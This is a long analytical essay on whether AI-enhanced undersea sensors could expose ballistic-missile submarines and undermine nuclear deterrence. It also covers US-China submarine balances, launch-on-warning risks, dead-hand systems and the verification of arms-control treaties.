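China is building the most ambitious network of undersea sensors. It finished a fibre-optic listening system connected to the shore in 2010, and in 2017 state media announced that China would spend more than 2 billion renminbi (about $300 million) over five years on a surveillance network, often called the "Underwater Great Wall", in the South and East China Seas. Erickson (2026), in *Statement for the Record*, for a US congressional commission, also lists seven ocean surveillance ships launched since 2017, a new patrol aircraft, and growing numbers of underwater gliders and drones. Asia Times describes a related programme, "Transparent Ocean", which has five layers from the seabed to space and includes underwater docks where drones can recharge. It also reports a forecast by the engineer David Stupples that AI could make the oceans transparent by the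 mid-2030s.

Erickson, who teaches at the US Naval War College, thinks these sensors are forming a layered system inside the First Island Chain, the line of islands from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines. Beyond it, China has fewer sensors and patrol aircraft, and Chinese naval experts think they know the ocean environment much less well than the US Navy does. The 2017 budget of $300 million also suggests a regional system, since it is a small fraction of the price of one American attack submarine. Horowitz cautions that public information about the programme is limited.

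The laboratory in Qingdao that leads "Transparent Ocean" reportedly hopes to put lasers on satellites that could locate submarines as deep as 500 metres. Stefanick's arithmetic shows how hard that would be. A satellite moves at about 7,000 metres a second, so it would have to fire about 2,000 pulses a second to hit a hull ten metres wide three times. At one joule a pulse, which one published model gives as the minimum, the laser would need two kilowatts. Any other object ten metres across would produce a false contact. Clouds cover 50 to nearly 80% of the sky over the Taiwan Strait and would block the beam, so the satellite would often lose track of submarines and be of little use for attacking them.

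The most widely reported Chinese claim is that AI could cut a submarine's chance of survival to 5%. Chen's *AI could cut a submarine’s survival chance to 5%* attributes the claim to a study published in August 2025 by a team led by Meng Hao at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute. The team's system combines data from helicopter-dropped sonar buoys, underwater sensors and radar with water temperature and salinity, and decides in real time where to search next.

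Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal, in RUSI's *Chinese Submarine Warfare* (2025), doubt that the figure reflects what China can do now. It comes from a computer simulation that assumed many layers of linked active and passive sensors, and presumably extensive data on the target's sound. They read it as support for a layered, AI-assisted defence, which they think would work mainly in narrow passages or waters that China already controls. Nothing in the reports shows that China has built and tested the necessary sensors, processors and communication links. DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) suggests that the claim may be psychological warfare.

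Even if the figure is accurate for the simulated situation, it matters little for American SSBNs. A helicopter can search only where it can fly safely, and an American SSBN can fire from thousands of kilometres outside that area. The figure matters more for American attack submarines, which would have to come close to China to sink an invasion fleet or hunt Chinese SSBNs.

### The case against

Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, published in *International Security*, examines the main candidate technologies and finds that only AI processing of passive sonar signals can improve detection of SSBNs. According to *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, a summary of his talk at MIT, quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors do not address what currently limits detection, and satellites and lasers would need advances far beyond anything plausible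 in the foreseeable future. He calls the gains from AI evolutionary rather than revolutionary, and considers a threat to SSBNs highly unlikely in the coming decades.

In the sonar equation, better software raises PG, the processing gain, but doesn't change how loud the submarine is or how noisy the sea is. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, extending the detection distance from one kilometre to ten takes 20 decibels, so the program would have to pick out a signal 100 times fainter. Even then, covering 30 million square kilometres would take 95,500 sensors. Stefanick reports that published neural networks still perform worse when the signal is weak compared with the noise. Both he and Sanchez had to rely on unclassified work, and navies have good reason to keep their best programs secret, so AI may already be further along than either could show.

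Stefanick goes further and argues that new technology will protect SSBNs faster than it threatens them. A navy can put sensors in its own waters, connect them by cable and repair them from nearby ports. It can also collect years of recordings there to train its software. An attacker has to do the same work far from home and in secret.

A hunter searching a bastion for an SSBN must pass through water that the defender can fill with sensors. Suppose the hunter can hear the SSBN from 10 kilometres, and the defender has hidden sensors that can each detect the hunter from one kilometre. If the SSBN barely moves, the chance that the defender finds the hunter first is n ÷ (n + 10), where n is the number of sensors. The size of the sea and the hunter's speed do not change this chance, because they affect both searches equally. Ten sensors give the defender a 50% chance, and 90 sensors give a 90%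 chance. The defender must still sink the hunter or drive it off, and a hunter that knew where the sensors were could avoid them.

A trailed SSBN can also deliberately lead its follower past hidden sensors. During the Cold War, American analysts called the removal of such followers "delousing". Decoys also help, and Russia is developing an underwater drone called Surrogat that can imitate a submarine and has an advertised range of 1,400 kilometres. A simpler decoy could play a recording of a real SSBN on a loop, and shallow water would filter out the high frequencies that might reveal it as a fake.

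Stefanick also doubts that drones could trail SSBNs across the open ocean, as Baker expects them to. Chinese researchers calculated that a large drone with an improved power source could travel 2,780 kilometres at about nine kilometres an hour, which would take about 12 days. An SSBN patrol lasts much longer, so each drone would have to hand over to another. If drones can signal over 10 kilometres, which Stefanick considers generous, one would have to be waiting every 10 kilometres, which means 100,000 drones across 10 million square kilometres. Better batteries would not reduce that number much, because it depends on the signalling distance. Louder signals would travel further but could also warn the submarine.

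Climate change may also make submarines harder to detect in some seas. *Climate Change and Military Power* simulated how sound travels underwater in the conditions of 1970 to 1999 and in those projected for 2070 to 2099 if greenhouse gas emissions stay high. Changes in temperature and salinity alter the speed of sound, and so the paths it takes. In four of the six areas studied, more sound was lost on the way in the later period, which shortens detection distances. In some conditions, a loss of only a few decibels can halve them. The effect was strongest in the Atlantic beyond the Bay of Biscay and more moderate in the Greenland Sea, the Sea of Japan and the Philippine Sea. It was small near Tenerife, and there was no significant increase in loss in the South China Sea. The simulations used a worst-case climate scenario and held all other terms of the sonar equation constant, so a quieter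 sea or better software could cancel the effect.

### Finding one submarine and tracking them all

In Stefanick's search, the ten hunters would on average have found about three of the five SSBNs after 60 days. The chance of having found all five would be only about 10% after 60 days and 77% after 180 days. As in the survivor calculation for launchers, a high average success rate can leave a low chance of getting every target.

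For a disarming strike, the attacker would also have to locate all five SSBNs at the same time. A hunter that finds one has to follow it until the other hunters have found the rest, so it cannot help them search. If it loses contact, it has to find that submarine again.

Satellites or aircraft that detect a submarine only occasionally would struggle to distinguish it from false contacts. Suppose an SSBN moves at eight kilometres an hour and a sensor detects it once a day. It could then be anywhere within 192 kilometres of its last position, an area of about 116,000 square kilometres. If the sensor also reports one false contact for every 10,000 square kilometres, the next picture shows about 12 false contacts in that area and at most one real one. Any of them could be the submarine, and a day later each would have about a dozen possible successors. With a picture every hour, the area shrinks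 to about 200 square kilometres, where false contacts would be rare. Tracking therefore needs frequent coverage and few false alarms, and no known sensor provides both against a slow, deep submarine.

The Cold War shortcut was to trail each SSBN from port, which avoids having to search for it. Satellites can watch ports, so an attacker would probably know when an SSBN had sailed. But the defender knows where the hunters will wait and can concentrate sensors and patrols there.

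Countries with few submarines may be vulnerable to the discovery of just one. Britain and France each usually keep a single SSBN at sea, and an attacker who could trail it and destroy the others in port would disarm the country. Without the protection that a larger fleet gives against a lucky discovery, they have to rely on the quietness of the boat on patrol. The size of the ocean still helps them, since an attacker has to search just as much water for one submarine as for ten.

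### American and Chinese submarines

The United States relies on making the first step of the search impossible. Its Ohio-class SSBNs are probably the quietest nuclear submarines in the world and have direct access to the Atlantic and the Pacific. Once at sea, they operate largely on their own, so the navy can use its other ships elsewhere. Stefanick considers them essentially invulnerable at sea now and probably for at least the next 20 years.

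China's SSBNs are louder and have less room to hide. Kirchberger (2023) describes China's home waters as mostly shallow, crowded seas without direct access to the open ocean, so its submarines must leave through closely watched passages. The Yellow Sea is at most 140 metres deep, less than the 170-metre length of an Ohio-class submarine. In 2009 US naval intelligence judged the Type 094, China's main SSBN, easier to detect than the Russian Akula. China has since improved it, but Black and Kaushal say it is still noisier than its British and American counterparts.

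American submarines may not be able to find a Chinese ballistic missile submarine (SSBN) on demand. James Fanell, a retired US Navy intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that Chinese SSBNs were not loud enough for the navy to be confident of finding them once a crisis had begun. He wanted American submarines to follow each one from the start of its patrol.

China can compensate by defending the waters where its SSBNs hide. Aircraft, surface ships, mines and seabed sensors can all threaten an American attack submarine there, and ship traffic and uneven sound conditions make the SSBNs harder to detect by sonar. The United States can't send ships or aircraft to support the submarine unless it first breaks through Chinese air defences. Defending these waters uses forces that China would also need in a war over Taiwan.

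Longer-range missiles make it easier for China to keep its submarines in these waters. The older JL-2, with a range of about 7,000 kilometres, posed little direct threat to the United States from the South China Sea. The JL-3, with a range of about 10,000 kilometres, can reach Hawaii and Alaska from the South China Sea, and much of the American west coast from the Bohai Sea in China's north-east. The next submarine, the Type 096, should be quieter. Erickson expects it to be China's first truly survivable SSBN, and perhaps able to patrol the open ocean. It would need less protection there, but it would have to get past the sensors in the straits to reach it.

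The United States also has a limited number of submarines for hunting SSBNs. About half of its 50 attack submarines were in the Pacific in 2022, and some are always in port or under repair. Sending ten after Chinese SSBNs would take up about 40% of the Pacific force, and in a war over Taiwan those submarines would be most useful for other work. In one simulated invasion of Taiwan reported by Asia Times, five American submarines sank 53 Chinese ships in two weeks. An American commander might have to choose between hunting SSBNs that had not fired and sinking ships already carrying troops to Taiwan.

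## What visibility does to nuclear deterrence and crises

Mutual nuclear deterrence depends on each side's belief that a first strike would bring a devastating reply. American missile submarines are enough to sustain that belief in Moscow and Beijing today. Better sensors could end that belief by making a disarming strike possible. They could also do harm much sooner, by making governments fear a strike that no rival can yet carry out.

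### Could a lead in AI make a disarming strike possible?

Govind Pimpale argues in detail that it could, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* He does not expect software alone to expose every missile. In his account, AI matters because it makes known but unaffordable hardware cheap enough to build. The argument has six steps:

1. By the mid-2030s AI does most software and design work, and either the United States or China has a clear lead in it. The lead grows, because better AI speeds up the development of its successors.
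2. AI cuts the cost of military hardware so much that the leader can afford huge satellite networks and missile defences.
3. The attack comes in peacetime, without warning. Silos, bomber bases, launcher garrisons and submarine ports are all in known places, so the attacker has to find only a few submarines at sea.
4. Missiles from submarines near the coast, or weapons in orbit, hit the silos in under ten minutes. Leaders need at least 15 minutes to assess a warning and order a reply, and cyberattacks would slow them further.
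5. Missile defences shoot down whatever survives.
6. The defender cannot adapt in time. Pimpale thinks the attacker would need two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead.

Pimpale expected that in the early 2030s AI would complete tasks lasting several days, but the software is advancing faster than that. In November 2026 the evaluator METR reported, in "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure", that public models succeed half the time on tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. Cheap hardware is less certain. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), a short version of the argument from the Foundation for American Innovation, predicts that costs will fall tenfold. But Pimpale concedes that AI stops speeding up a project once engineers cannot run physical tests any faster.

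The argument is more plausible with the United States as the attacker and China as the target, because submarines are a much bigger obstacle for a Chinese attacker. China would have to search tens of millions of square kilometres for very quiet boats, and Sanchez considers a threat to them highly unlikely for decades.

Pimpale says missile defence makes the scheme viable, because even a very good strike would miss something. By his figures, the United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with a 55% chance of success. If China had 30 warheads left, slightly more than CSIS expects after an American strike in the 2030s, and all 44 interceptors were fired at them, about ten warheads would get through on average. Seven interceptors for each warhead, or 210 in total, would give an 89% chance of stopping all 30. If each warhead travelled with ten decoys that the defence could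 not tell apart from it, the same result would take more than 2,300 interceptors. This is why he imagines thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit.

An attacker could hardly build all that in secret. It might disguise weapons in orbit as data centres, for example, but Pimpale admits that a spy could expose this. A defender who noticed the construction would have much of the two to five years to add missiles and decoys, which are cheaper than interceptors.

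### Why deterrence will probably survive

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026 that AI will probably not end nuclear deterrence, partly because no state can rehearse a disarming strike. A state can't test malware on a rival's nuclear command network, because the rival might mistake the intrusion for the start of an attack, and it can't practise destroying every submarine at once. Lalwani imagines an adviser telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. To order a strike, the president would have to trust that the system had not mistaken decoys for weapons, and risk American cities on that judgment.

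They also think the defender may not need equally good AI to protect itself. It can hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers or drive the real ones faster. But Pimpale expects an attacker with better AI to defeat such measures faster than the defender can devise them. Winter-Levy expects institutions to slow the attacker too, because even after a sudden breakthrough the attacker would have to test the system, rewrite its plans and rehearse thousands of steps without alerting the defender.

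Iran's quick reopening of its underground missile sites gives some support to Winter-Levy and Lalwani's argument. But its crews did much of that work after a ceasefire, which the victim of a nuclear first strike would not get.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani are less confident about a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months. If the leading country advanced faster than its rivals could adapt, it would open what they call a window of vulnerability, and the rivals might not notice. Rivals could see new interceptors or seabed sensors, but they couldn't see a program that extracts more from intelligence the United States already collects, so a nervous government can never be sure that no such program exists.

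### What doubt does to nuclear forces

A state can protect a vulnerable missile by firing it before the enemy's warhead arrives. Under launch on warning, leaders may fire when satellites and radars indicate an attack. Under launch under attack, they fire as the first warheads explode on their territory, as the term is used by Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States. In her 2021 paper *The Standstill Conundrum*, she predicts that the five official nuclear powers could lose the ability to hide their retaliatory forces at roughly the same time, 20 to 25 years later. Mobile launchers and submarines would then have to stand on high alert, as silo missiles already do.

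Official policies have already moved some way in this direction. A White House official said in 1997 that the United States would confirm detonations before retaliating, and Pimpale thinks it probably still would. But Russia's 2024 doctrine allows a nuclear response once Russia has reliable information about a massive air or missile attack crossing its border. A Chinese military document permits China to launch after confirming an attack but before the warheads land.

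Warning systems have failed several times. In 1967 a solar flare disabled American radars, and officials briefly suspected Soviet jamming. In 1980, according to Pimpale, President Carter's national security adviser was told at night that hundreds of missiles were on their way, and learned the alarm was false a minute before he meant to call the president. In 1983 sunlight on clouds caused a Soviet satellite to report a missile launch.

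People doubted those alarms in time, but a government that expects to lose its missiles within ten minutes has less opportunity to question a warning. Suppose a serious false alarm occurs once every ten years and leaders launch in response 1% of the time. The chance of an accidental nuclear war over 50 years is then about 5%. If fear of losing the missiles raises the launch rate to 5%, that chance rises to about 22%.

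Leaders who need 15 minutes cannot use a ten-minute warning, so a frightened state may hand the decision to someone else. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, suggest that states could give launch authority to more people, or build "dead hand" systems that fire unless somebody regularly stops them. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in case an attack killed its leaders. Winter-Levy describes it as designed to retaliate automatically, but Pimpale says it only passed launch authority to a bunker, and that Soviet planners rejected full automation as too dangerous. According to the Modern War Institute, Russia reportedly still maintains Perimeter, and North Korea announced in 2022 that an attack endangering its command system would bring an automatic nuclear strike.

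Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, expect the states most worried about the survival of their retaliatory forces to accept the riskiest automation. They add that well-designed automation could reduce accidents and give leaders more time, for instance by processing warning data faster.

Building more missiles is slower, but it does not force anyone to decide within minutes. According to Pentagon figures that Pimpale cites, China's stockpile grew from the low 200s in 2020 to 600 warheads in 2025 and may reach 1,000 by 2030. By Schelling's reasoning, a larger force should calm both sides because it is harder to disarm. The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge (2019) explains why Washington may be alarmed even if China wants only a force that can survive an attack. American planners want to be able to limit the damage of a nuclear war by destroying part of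 the enemy's arsenal, so that China would fear escalation more than the United States does.

Supporters of this policy, called damage limitation, point out that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Winter-Levy notes that most academic theorists disagree, since even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons would be devastating. Damage limitation also reduces the harm a government expects to suffer if it strikes first, so a frightened government would strike at a lower perceived risk of being attacked.

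### How a conventional war could threaten nuclear forces by accident

American forces fighting over Taiwan might unintentionally destroy Chinese nuclear weapons. Talmadge (2017), in *Would China Go Nuclear?*, argues that China could interpret conventional attacks on its missiles, submarines, air defences and command systems as the start of an attempt to disarm it. In wartime, its leaders would probably interpret such attacks pessimistically, and they might then choose a limited nuclear strike as the least bad option. As Al Majalla's *Beijing's Nuclear Option* presents the argument, the strike would be small enough to avoid full-scale American retaliation.

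Better identification could reduce this danger, but persistent tracking could increase it. Suppose American drones destroy 200 Chinese launchers that their operators believe are conventional, but one in 20 carries a nuclear missile. China loses ten launchers from a nuclear force of 100, or five if software halves the error rate. Either way, Chinese commanders also see drones following the rest of the nuclear force and can't tell whether the drones are gathering data for a conventional campaign or a nuclear strike.

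In *Dangerous Confidence?*, Cunningham and Fravel (2019) expect more restraint, based on Chinese-language writings and interviews with Chinese strategists. Chinese experts doubt that anyone could control escalation once a state had used a nuclear weapon, so leaders would hesitate to use even one. China's operational doctrine plans only for retaliation. This evidence applies most directly to a China whose arsenal seems safe, and less to one whose leaders believe they are about to lose the ability to retaliate, which is the case that worries Talmadge.

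In Arcanum's *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2018), a critic whom Talmadge had quoted replies that the nuclear threshold in a war between the United States and China is very high. He reads her argument as assuming that the United States would immediately launch a full-scale air and missile assault. American leaders could choose not to. In the base-case runs of the CSIS war game, China's invasion of Taiwan failed even though American players did not attack airfields in mainland China.

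Attacks on nuclear forces have not so far led to nuclear retaliation. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, reports that India attacked infrastructure related to Pakistan's nuclear weapons during their 2025 war, and that Ukraine destroyed nuclear-capable Russian bombers in Operation Spiderweb. However, these cases do not test the most dangerous situation in Talmadge's argument, because neither Pakistan nor Russia came close to losing its whole arsenal.

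### Have leaders acted on such fears?

History gives some reason for calm. Only the United States had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use them against the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy attributes this to ethics, politics and the wish not to start another war. In 1983, according to Pimpale, a secret American study found that under generous assumptions the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos, while the US Navy was tracking almost all Soviet missile submarines. President Reagan did not attack. If leaders did not act on advantages that large, a change of a few percentage points in launcher survival may hardly influence them in a crisis.

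The same leaders did react to vulnerability when they planned their forces. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, the United States began keeping some nuclear bombers in the air at all times, hurried to build missiles that it could fire at short notice, and set up radars in the far north. Gottemoeller observes that Americans never knew how real the danger of a disarming strike was, yet prepared for it for almost 70 years. This record weakens the fear that a small advantage will tempt someone to strike, but not the fear of accidents, which come from the alert levels and launch procedures that governments adopt in response to vulnerability.

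The record also has a gap, because no leader has ever had good reason to believe that a strike would work completely.

### Warning of an attack, and the invasion of 2022

Sensors also make surprise attacks harder. In 2006 Lieber and Press described how the United States could prepare a disarming strike on Russia without seeming to. Submarines on patrol would stay out late while their replacements sailed on schedule, so Russia would notice only a few late returns. A rival that watched every port continuously could see the number of submarines at sea rise. It could then send its launchers out of their garrisons, and the strike would miss most of its targets.

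The best test of early warning for a land invasion is Russia's attack on Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The United States had been exposing the plan since early December 2021, when American officials told reporters that Russia might attack with up to 175,000 troops and commercial satellite pictures showed the camps. In early February, officials said Russia was planning to film a fake Ukrainian attack as a pretext. On 17 February the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, told the UN Security Council to expect a pretext, then missile strikes and cyberattacks, then an advance on targets that included Kyiv. President Biden said the next day that he was convinced President Putin had decided to invade.

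Russia invaded anyway. Its leaders apparently expected a quick victory and had little reason to fear American intervention, because Biden had said in December that he would not send troops to fight in Ukraine. The warnings gave Western governments time to prepare sanctions and made Russian pretexts less believable. But the Ukrainian government worried about panic and economic damage and ordered a general mobilisation only on the day of the invasion.

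Exposing an attack in advance should deter an attacker whose plan depends on surprise. Russia thought it could win in Ukraine without surprise, but a disarming nuclear strike depends on it. Early warning may therefore prevent such strikes more reliably than it prevents invasions, though a threatened state that sends out its launchers in response may alarm its rival.

### Inspections that help the attacker

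Sensors can also help states check treaties, though a treaty needs more than good information. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals seldom agree not to arm, when doing so could save them a great deal of money and inspectors could make cheating visible. They argue that inspections reveal more than compliance. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns where the base is and how its guards protect it.

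They model one state that might secretly arm and another that monitors it. Leaving out the discount for later gains, a deal without inspections can hold if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that one period of secret work produces a new weapon, and τ is the chance that the rival detects the work if it produces no weapon. S is the value the deal saves by avoiding an arms race or war, G is what the cheater gains from having the weapon instead of losing the deal, and k is the cost of the work. The left side is the reward the cheater expects to lose, and the right side is the cheater's expected profit.

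If λ is 0.1, S is 20, G is 100 and k is 2, cheating brings an expected profit of 8, and the deal holds if the rival detects at least a third of the attempts. Satellites that catch half of them are enough without inspectors. If satellites catch only a tenth, inspectors could make up the difference, but suppose their visits also raise the share of the inspected state's 100 mobile launchers that the rival can locate from half to 95%. If the rival can destroy whatever it locates, a strike would leave five launchers instead of 50, and the inspected state would be safer without the treaty.

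The historical cases fit this fairly well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could watch under construction for years, but not aircraft or armies. Britain refused the inspections that limits on aircraft and armies would have needed, partly because inspectors would have seen how few weapons it had in store. In the 1990s, Iraq obstructed inspectors most at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that guarded him. Coe and Vaynman argue that he did so because he feared a coup with American help, not because he was hiding weapons.

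Satellites changed what states could agree on. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but reached a similar agreement in 1972, after satellite surveillance had improved. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles was harder to agree on because it covered mobile launchers. American negotiators first asked for inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that they could not accept Soviet inspections on those terms either. The final treaty relied on narrower inspections, and a sensor at one Soviet factory showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

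*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) applies the same reasoning to small satellites, drones and AI, and its conclusion is mixed but rather pessimistic. Satellites that work without the other side's consent make agreements easier. Tools that need consent help only if their owner can prove that they collect nothing beyond the agreed facts, and the proof may reveal how they work. As satellites get better at locating launchers, states may find inspections easier to accept, but only because they will already have lost much of the secrecy that inspections threatened.

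### What governments could agree on

Governments are negotiating very little on nuclear arms control at present. Russia suspended its part in New START's transparency measures in 2023 (American Academy of Arts and Sciences, *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*), and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Kimball wrote in September that the Trump administration had not engaged constructively with Russia or China since then. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) thinks many proposals wrongly assume that hostile states will give up weapons they consider essential. It also thinks Washington tends to overlook violations to keep an agreement alive.

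Gottemoeller proposes that nuclear states declare their retaliatory forces off limits to targeting. At sea, this could mean patrol areas in which no navy tracks missile submarines. Such a promise would be hard to check, because a submarine that trails another is itself hard to detect. In Coe and Vaynman's model, τ would be low and G high. Hunters would also know where to look. If the United States confined its submarines to 3 million square kilometres instead of 30 million, an enemy who broke the promise could search the area in a tenth of the time. Russia and China would risk less, since rivals already know roughly where their submarines patrol.

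Limits on sensors would be hard to verify. Governments can count radar satellites, but nobody can count improvements in software from outside. Private companies own many of the satellites, and limiting them would also hurt the defender, because they help to expose invasions and verify treaties. Pimpale suggests that AI programs could inspect secret sites and then have their memories wiped, and that the leading state could promise to hand over missile designs or AI models if it cheated. The weaker state would need some way to examine an inspection program before trusting it, because its rival might have built it.

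A state can deploy decoys without an agreement with its rivals, and they protect mobile launchers cheaply. But they make treaties harder to verify, and the 1972 agreement banned deliberate concealment that would impede verification. Inspectors could avoid this problem by counting missiles as they leave the factory. They would then know how many launchers a state could arm, while the decoys would still hide where those launchers were.

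A promise not to attack warning satellites has better prospects. The 1972 agreement barred each side from interfering with the other's means of verification, and Gottemoeller wants to extend that rule to the new sensors. Governments would usually notice a violation quickly, and the promise would benefit both sides, because a blinded government is more likely to launch by mistake. If states kept the promise even during a conventional war, the loss of several satellites at once would be strong evidence that a nuclear strike was coming, though a technical failure might then cause more alarm.

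A promise not to attack warning satellites would be hard to keep if the same satellites also guided conventional missiles, since an enemy losing ships to those missiles would have good reason to shoot the satellites down. States would have to put their warning sensors on separate satellites and tell their rivals which ones they were.
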